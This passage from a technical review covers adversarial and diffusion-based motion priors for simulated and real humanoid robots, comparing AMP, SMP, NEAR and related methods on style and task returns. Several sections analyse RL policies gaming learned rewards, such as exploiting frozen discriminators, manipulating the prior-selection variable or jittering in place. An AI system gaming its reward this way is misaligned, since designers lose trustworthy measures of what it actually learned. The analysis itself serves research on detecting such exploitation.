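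Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, measured the effect of a boundary for fall recovery. They criticise the fixed threshold used by Lu and colleagues and replace it with a measure of recovery progress, $\alpha$, which rises from 0 for a fallen robot to 1 for one that is ready to walk. (It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the relevance weights.) Three discriminators score one frame, five frames and ten frames of movement, and their rewards count in the proportions

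$$(1-\alpha)^2 \;:\; 4\alpha(1-\alpha) \;:\; \alpha^2$$

Halfway through a recovery, the five-frame discriminator provides two thirds of the style reward and the other two provide a sixth each. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a version that uses only the discriminator with the largest share. This version switches abruptly between discriminators at $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, where neighbouring shares are equal. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which the robot got up, followed a walking command and did not fall again, averaged over three starting postures.

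| Terrain | One discriminator | Three, switched abruptly | Three, blended gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95.4 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Gravel | 90.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| 10° slope | 82.5 | 83.5 | 93.3 |
| 15° slope | 73.9 | 76.0 | 89.2 |

Three discriminators with abrupt switching gained only one or two points over a single discriminator. On everything but flat ground, most of the improvement came from blending them. The real robot, running the policy trained with abrupt switching, got up, resumed recovery movements while already upright, and fell again. No discriminator runs on the robot, so the policy must have learned this behaviour in training, where almost identical states on either side of a switching boundary had earned reward for different movements.

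Blending needs a more detailed specification. The measure of recovery progress combines six errors, including foot slip, knee angles and how far the centre of mass lies inside the area of support. Designers must choose a weight for each error, and the acceptable knee angles depend on the terrain. They therefore still do much of the reward engineering that the prior was meant to replace, but now they do it when writing the rule that controls the prior.

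*SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a humanoid footballer a separate discriminator for each skill, such as trapping, dribbling and shooting. When the command changes, the style reward shifts gradually from one discriminator to the next. Replacing the separate discriminators with a shared one lowered the success rate from 88.0% to 79.5% on a dribble followed by a shot. On a longer sequence, the rate fell only from 81.7% to 79.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance in 1,000 trials.

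Ye and colleagues also exclude any movement that spans a change of command from the discriminators' training, because it is not a clean example of either skill. This is sensible for learning the skills, but a strange movement that scored well during a switch might go on being rewarded indefinitely, because the discriminators would never train on it.

### Policies that can influence the switching rule

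When an operator or a random schedule picks the skill during training, as in the work of Vollenweider and colleagues, the policy has no influence over which discriminator scores it. But if the choice depends on the robot's own state, the policy can influence it. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, for example, the policy can switch discriminators by changing the robot's tilt.

A robot could earn more style reward by getting up than by running if the recovery discriminator is easier to satisfy than the locomotion discriminator. Suppose the locomotion discriminator outputs 0.3 for the robot's imperfect running and the recovery discriminator outputs 0.5 for its getting up. With Lu and colleagues' reward of $-\log(1-D)$ and their weight of 0.5, getting up then earns 0.17 more per step than running. The task reward's penalty for falling may well outweigh this, but Merel and colleagues' humanoid did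 get into a loop of falling and getting up, despite a reward for standing.

In *Humanoid Dodgeball*, the ball's predicted path is measured relative to the robot, so when a ball comes straight at the robot, moving slightly left is enough to select the leftward clips. This is probably harmless, and even useful, because dodging to either side would work.

The rule in *UniReLo* offers a more worrying opportunity, because $\alpha$ also controls the task reward:

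$$R^{\text{task}} = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{rise}} + \alpha\,R^{\text{command}}$$

The reward for rising weights height at 4.5 and being upright at 1, while the reward for following commands weights its two terms at 0.65 and 1. If each term is at most 1, a robot that stands tall and follows its command earns 1.65 when $\alpha = 1$ but about 3.6 when $\alpha = 0.5$. It could gain by standing up and keeping its measured progress low, for example by letting its feet slip. Xu and colleagues also include rewards for good support and penalties for slipping, which discourage this, and the robot trained with their full method did learn to walk after getting up.

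When Xu and colleagues removed those extra terms but kept $\alpha$, the real robot could reach the target height with its feet badly placed, and in simulation it followed commands worse than any other version. They attribute this to the missing guidance, which may be the full explanation, but a policy that was exploiting $\alpha$ would behave in much the same way. Comparing the values of $\alpha$ during training with and without the extra terms would help distinguish the two explanations. None of these studies reports a test of whether a policy manipulates the rule that selects its prior.

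## Exploiting a frozen discriminator, and priors trained without an opponent

For every new task, a designer has to keep the motion clips and train a new AMP discriminator alongside the policy. It would be more convenient to freeze a trained discriminator and reuse it as a fixed reward. ASE did this, but it relied on its low-level policy to keep the movement natural, and a policy that controls the joints directly is not restricted in this way.

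### Why a frozen discriminator makes errors

A discriminator learns only to distinguish the reference data from one policy's movement. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* explains that the discriminator's scores are therefore accurate for those two kinds of movement but often arbitrary for any other.

Continued training would correct an error as the policy began to exploit it, but a frozen discriminator keeps its errors.

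A discriminator from the end of training may also be poorly prepared for a new policy. By then the old policy moves much like the clips, so the discriminator has recently trained on small differences between the two. A new policy starts by flailing and falling. The discriminator may not have trained on such movement for thousands of rounds, because the replay buffer in the 2021 method covers only about the last 24.

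Two experiments in *NEAR* show that these scores can be unreliable. In the first, an AMP discriminator scored recorded walking with random distortions added. The average score fell as the distortions grew, but scores for equally distorted movements varied so widely that a more distorted movement could outscore a less distorted one. In the second, the researchers paused a policy's training and retrained the discriminator on the policy's movement. Within 75 updates, the discriminator could perfectly distinguish that movement from the recorded clips. The policies in this test had completed less than a tenth of their normal training, but the result suggests that a policy can score well on one discriminator without closely resembling the data.

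### Twelve styles of walking

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen discriminator in *SMP*. Their simulated humanoid had to reach a target location while moving in one of 12 styles from 100STYLE, 20 hours of recordings of people moving in 100 different ways. For each style, they trained a policy and a discriminator with AMP, froze the discriminator, and used it to train new policies on the same task.

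A separate classifier network, trained on the 100STYLE recordings to recognise each style, measured the style of the movement. It played no part in the reward, so the policies were not trained to fool it. It does not fully test naturalness, since a character could have the right style and still stamp its feet. It also learned from the same recordings as the motion priors and may share some of their blind spots. But it is more independent than the discriminator scores and feature distances that many other studies rely on.

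The table shows five of the styles and the average over all 12. The SMP columns are for the paper's own method, described below.

| Style | Return, AMP | Return, frozen | Return, SMP | Style accuracy, AMP | Style accuracy, frozen | Style accuracy, SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroPlane | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.995 |
| HandsBetweenLegs | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.850 | 0.690 | 0.000 | 0.978 |
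| CrossOver | 0.866 | 0.470 | 0.879 | 0.994 | 0.320 | 0.994 |
| Zombie | 0.872 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.649 | 0.996 |
| Skip | 0.875 | 0.512 | 0.891 | 0.985 | 0.425 | 0.646 |
| Average of 12 | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.205 | 0.962 |

With frozen discriminators, the policies kept most of their task return but lost most of their style. The clearest case is the AeroPlane style, in which the character spreads its arms. The return was slightly higher than with ordinary AMP, but the classifier never recognised the style, so the task return alone would have made the training look successful.

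Low style accuracy alone does not prove that the policies exploited the discriminator, because they might have earned little style reward and concentrated on the task. Mu and colleagues also found that the frozen discriminator misclassified more and more of the policy's movement as reference motion during training. Good imitation could explain this, but the classifier's results rule it out for most of the styles. Mu and colleagues conclude that the policies exploited the discriminator's errors, often with unnatural movements that it scored highly. This is the most likely explanation for both results.

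The outcome also seems to have depended on luck. Accuracy for the Chicken style averaged 0.306, with a standard deviation of 0.530. If Mu and colleagues trained three policies per style, as they did in their single-clip tests, these figures fit one policy that scored about 0.92 and two that scored 0. A designer who trained only the successful policy would have concluded that frozen discriminators work.

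### When the task return collapsed too

In a second experiment, freezing the discriminator ruined task performance as well. Three of the four tasks used running clips from LaFAN1, another motion-capture collection, as reference data. The fourth, following a target speed, used only three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

| Task | Return with no prior | AMP | AMP, frozen | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
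| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.914 |
| Target location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.793 |
| Dodgeball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 | 0.733 |
| Target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 | 0.918 |

On the target-location task, policies with a frozen discriminator averaged 0.771 in the first experiment but only 0.101 in the second. Mu and colleagues blame unfamiliar movements, which the discriminator rewards incorrectly, leading the policy towards behaviour that does not suit the task.

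The result then depends on which movements the discriminator overrates. If it overrates an odd way of walking, the policy can walk to the target that way and collect both rewards. If it overrates a movement that leads nowhere, such as rocking on the spot, the policy may give up the task reward to collect the style reward. However, Mu and colleagues do not report the style rewards in this experiment, so the policies may instead have got stuck because the discriminator gave them no useful guidance.

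A third test removed the task reward, leaving imitation as the only objective. Policies trained on single clips with frozen discriminators had more than five times the average position error of AMP policies. The error for walking rose only moderately, from 0.028 to 0.044, but the error for the cartwheel rose from 0.043 to 0.419. A frozen discriminator can therefore fail even without a competing task reward.

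### Learning from noise instead of an opponent

A discriminator needs examples of bad movement, and AMP gets them from the policy. The alternative is to make them by adding random noise to the reference clips. A network can then learn from the reference data alone how to correct distorted movement, so its accuracy does not depend on which mistakes a particular policy made.

Noise makes scores more reliable far from the data because it puts training examples there. Suppose the knee bend is the same in every clip, recorded as 0, and a new policy produces a bend of 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, training examples almost never come near 3, so the network's output there is unreliable. With a standard deviation of 3, about a third of the examples lie at least 3 units from 0, and in each of them the correct answer is to move back towards 0.

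However, heavy noise hides detail. A network that has to recognise a walk through it cannot detect a trembling foot, so methods of this kind use several levels of noise.

NEAR trains a network to give each state transition a score $e(x, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. If $x$ is a recorded transition and $x'$ is the same transition with noise added, training makes the slope of the score point back towards the original:

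$$\nabla_{x'}\, e(x', \sigma) \approx \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}$$

The score therefore rises towards the data from every direction where the noise has placed examples. Training uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01 times the normal variation of the features. The policy starts to learn only after this training is complete, with $e$ as its style reward. It begins with the score for the heaviest noise, moves to the next lighter level when its average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return falls too far.

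Training with NEAR took slightly longer than with AMP, and the results were mixed. On walking, the two methods had the same pose error, but NEAR's policy moved at 1.25 m/s, close to the 1.31 m/s in the recordings, while AMP's moved at 1.87 m/s. NEAR's policy also had less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) than AMP's, though its pelvis still had almost three times the jerk of the recorded one. On single clips NEAR was clearly worse, with a pose error of 0.66 metres on a mummy-style walk compared with AMP's 0.41. NEAR's return also often dropped when the noise level changed late in training, because the new score was poorly defined for some of the policy's movement.

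### Scoring movement with a diffusion model

A score-matching motion prior (SMP), the method that Mu and colleagues proposed, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The network trains on pieces of motion ten frames long. Training takes a recorded piece $x^0$, chooses one of 50 noise levels $i$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\; x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\epsilon$$

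The constant $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network receives $x^i$ and has to predict $\epsilon$.

To score a policy, SMP takes the last ten frames of its movement, $\tilde x$, and adds fresh noise in the same way. The frozen network predicts the noise, and the reward is high if the prediction $\hat\epsilon$ is close to the noise actually added:

$$r^{\text{SMP}} = \exp\left(-\frac{w_s}{3}\sum_{i\,\in\,\{22,\,15,\,8\}} \frac{\|\hat\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i\|^2}{\mu_i}\right)$$

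The sum covers three fixed noise levels, of which 22 is the heaviest. The constant $w_s$ sets how quickly the reward falls, and $\mu_i$ is a running average of the error at each level. This average can change during training, so the reward for a given movement can also change, even though the network stays the same.

It may seem odd to judge a movement by how well a network predicts random noise. But predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean movement underneath. If $\hat x$ is that guess, the mixing formula gives

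$$\|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\|^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_i}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\|\tilde x - \hat x\|^2$$

The network was trained only on the reference data, so its estimate resembles movement from the clips. The error measures how far the policy's movement is from this natural-looking version of it. Errors tend to be larger with light noise because the fraction at the front of the formula is large there. Dividing by $\mu_i$ keeps those errors from dominating the sum.

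Heavy noise has a loophole that a simple example makes visible. Suppose a person in the clips always leans to one side or the other, by 1 or by −1, equally often and never anything in between. For an ideal network, the average errors are:

| Noise | Policy leans by 1, as in the clips | Policy stays at 0, which never occurs in the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ($\bar\alpha = 0.1$) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Light ($\bar\alpha = 0.9$) | 0.04 | 6.7 |

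Under heavy noise the network can hardly distinguish the two sides, so it predicts a value near the average, 0. A policy that stays at 0 then scores better than one that moves like the clips. Under light noise the network predicts one side or the other, and a policy that stays at 0 receives a heavy penalty. Mu and colleagues likewise warn that too much noise can lead to generic or averaged behaviour, while light noise gives unreliable scores for movement far from the data.

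The choice of levels mattered less than this example might suggest. With three heavier levels, the running and backflip errors stayed about the same, but the cartwheel's rose from 0.043 to 0.172. Using the same three levels every time mattered more. Earlier methods picked one level at random for each score, which made the reward very noisy. Policies learning a backflip this way tended to stand still or fall backwards, much as AMP's front flip had turned into a shuffle.

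SMP no longer needs the clips once the diffusion model has been trained. The model can generate movement as well as score it, so it also supplies the random starting poses. A single network covers all 100 styles because it takes the style's name as an extra input. Mu and colleagues also combined the arm movements of one style with the leg movements of another, although no recordings of the combination existed.

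Unlike a discriminator that keeps learning, the fixed network cannot lower the reward for an overused movement, because it has no information about how often the policy makes each movement. If half the clips show walking and half show hopping, a policy that only walks gets the same score per step as one that does both. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that SMP is prone to mode collapse, especially with large datasets.

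### SMP compared with AMP

SMP matched AMP's average style accuracy of 0.962 with one network for all 12 styles, whereas AMP needed a separate discriminator for each. AMP's one weak style was HandsBetweenLegs, at 0.690, and SMP's was Skip, at 0.646, with large differences between runs. The two methods also had the same average position error when imitating single clips.

The largest difference was on Dodgeball, where SMP scored 0.733 and AMP 0.233. A ball flies at the character at 20 to 25 m/s from up to ten metres away, which leaves at most half a second to react, and the episode ends if it hits. Policies trained with SMP learned to jump and dodge, although the clips showed only running. Mu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training becomes unstable when a task requires movement very different from the data.

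The comparison was somewhat uneven because AMP used weights of 0.5 for both task and style throughout, while SMP's weights varied by task. On Dodgeball, SMP used 0.6 for task and 1.2 for style. Better weights might have helped AMP, but lowering the style weight probably would not have, since a policy with no style reward scored only 0.277. *Humanoid Dodgeball* trained a robot to dodge using adversarial priors, but its reference data showed people dodging, so AMP's difficulty may be specific to skills missing from the reference clips.

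Mu and colleagues include Peng, lead author of the 2021 AMP paper, so the team had the expertise to run AMP properly, though it also had an interest in its new method doing well. Mo and colleagues have since used SMP as one of the frozen base priors for their context-dependent method, and *ExpertGen* (2026) describes a version of SMP that scores short sequences of actions instead of body movement.

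Reusing the prior saves a designer the work of storing and selecting clips for each new policy, which may matter more if the recordings are private, but it does not save computing time. Training a policy to reach targets in the HighKnees style took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 hours with AMP, partly because SMP's network is larger and covers 100 styles. Training the diffusion model typically takes up to another five hours, though only once. *PFM-HR* (2026) criticises SMP for the computation needed for scoring and for needing clips with their frames in order. Its own frozen prior scores single poses. A single pose cannot show whether someone is walking forwards or backwards, but the prior only adjusts a tracking reward that already supplies the order.

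SMP also worked on a real Unitree G1, which walked, recovered from pushes and performed a spin-kick. The training reward kept only two hand-written penalties, for abrupt actions and for contact between body parts, far fewer than in the AMP studies of real humanoids. However, Mu and colleagues present these results as demonstrations, without measurements of landing forces or energy use.

### Refitting the prior to each policy

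*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also does without a discriminator, but its prior keeps learning. Before every policy update, the method uses optimal transport to pair pieces of the policy's latest movement with recorded pieces so that the total distance between partners is small. It then draws a straight line from each piece of policy movement to its partner and trains a network to give scores that rise along that line. These scores guide the policy in the gap between its own movement and the recorded clips, where a discriminator's scores are arbitrary.

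The score also subtracts a term that is high near the policy's own recent movement, so overused movements lose reward, as they do in AMP. The method therefore guards against tricks that the policy repeats better than a frozen prior does, but the designer has to keep the clips and refit the network for each new policy.

Zou and colleagues trained a simulated G1 on a seven-second walking clip, with no task reward. When episodes started from poses in the clip, the robot walked at 0.73 m/s, compared with 0.48 m/s for AMP. When every episode started from the same standing pose, it walked at 0.34 m/s and fell in 129 of 1,024 trials. The AMP robot never fell, but it stood still, and its leg joints moved through less than 3% of the recorded range.

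Survival bias may explain part of the AMP result, but probably not all of it, because the new method's reward is never negative either and its robot learned to walk. The discriminator probably also gave too little guidance on how to get from standing to walking, although Zou and colleagues caution that their results do not establish this.

Another test used a simpler reward that averaged the matching recordings into a single target. Averaging mixed different phases of the walk, which removed almost 90% of the leg velocity from the target, and the robot trained with this reward also hardly moved. This result is a practical example of the danger that averaging poses for SMP under heavy noise.

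This is early evidence from one clip and one training run per method. Training was also short, at 50 million steps compared with 100 to 300 million in the 2021 AMP experiments, so AMP might have done better with more steps. Zou and colleagues did not compare their method with SMP.

### Whether policies can game a fixed diffusion prior

SMP's network is also frozen, so nothing corrects its errors if a policy finds them. Because it is trained with noise, its scores are reliable over a wider range of movements than a discriminator's, but that range is still limited. Random noise also differs from a policy's mistakes, which are often systematic, such as a constant lean or a foot that slides at every step. Like AMP, SMP receives no contact forces, so a movement that lands too hard could still earn full reward.

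The best evidence that SMP resists gaming is the experiment with 12 styles. Training in one style ran for 600 million steps, at least twice as long as in the 2021 AMP experiments. At the end of training, the independent classifier recognised 11 of the 12 styles at least 97% of the time. Frozen discriminators failed badly on the same task.

The Skip style is the exception. SMP's task return there was higher than AMP's but its style accuracy was much lower, which is the pattern gaming would produce. The policies may have exploited an error in the diffusion model, or settled on a similar style that the classifier labels differently. Comparing the style rewards of the good and bad runs would help distinguish these explanations. If the rewards were equally high in both, the prior did not separate the bad runs' movement from skipping.

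A clearer case of gaming comes from a 2024 master's thesis, an earlier version of *NEAR*, which tested a weaker form of the method with 10 noise levels instead of 50. The policies often jittered forwards and backwards without going anywhere. Yet on running, this version had a lower pose error than the full method, 0.39 metres compared with 0.62, possibly because of the jitter. This shows that a policy can exploit a fixed prior learned from noise, and that a standard measure of quality can fail to detect it. A well-trained prior may not fail in the same way, because the network in this test had learned the data poorly.

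The published version of *NEAR* adds that both its method and AMP tend to get stuck when the clips contain movements in both directions. If a small step forwards and the same step in reverse are equally common, a character can rock back and forth using only transitions found in the clips. SMP's ten-frame window should make this rocking easier to detect, but a policy could still repeat a longer movement.

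*EasyTune* (2026) reports how a motion generator can fail when it is over-optimised for a reward that measures agreement with a text description. When the text describes a person who stands up, lifts a foot and puts it down, the over-trained model can produce someone who lifts the foot again and again. This is not evidence about SMP, because that reward depends on the text, but the same kind of repetition could also score well under a prior that evaluates short pieces of movement.

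For one task, carrying a box, Mu and colleagues did cap the style reward at the current task reward or 0.3, whichever was higher. They added the cap because the clips captured contact with the box imperfectly, but it also stops a character from earning the full style reward by walking around naturally without the box. It does not stop a policy from exploiting the diffusion model while performing the task well.

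None of these studies optimised a policy against a fixed diffusion prior to find out when the prior fails. Such a test could use a task that strongly favours unnatural movement, continue training long after the return levels off, and compare the prior's reward with a style classifier's score or with people's ratings. If the reward kept rising while the other measures fell, the policy would be exploiting the prior.
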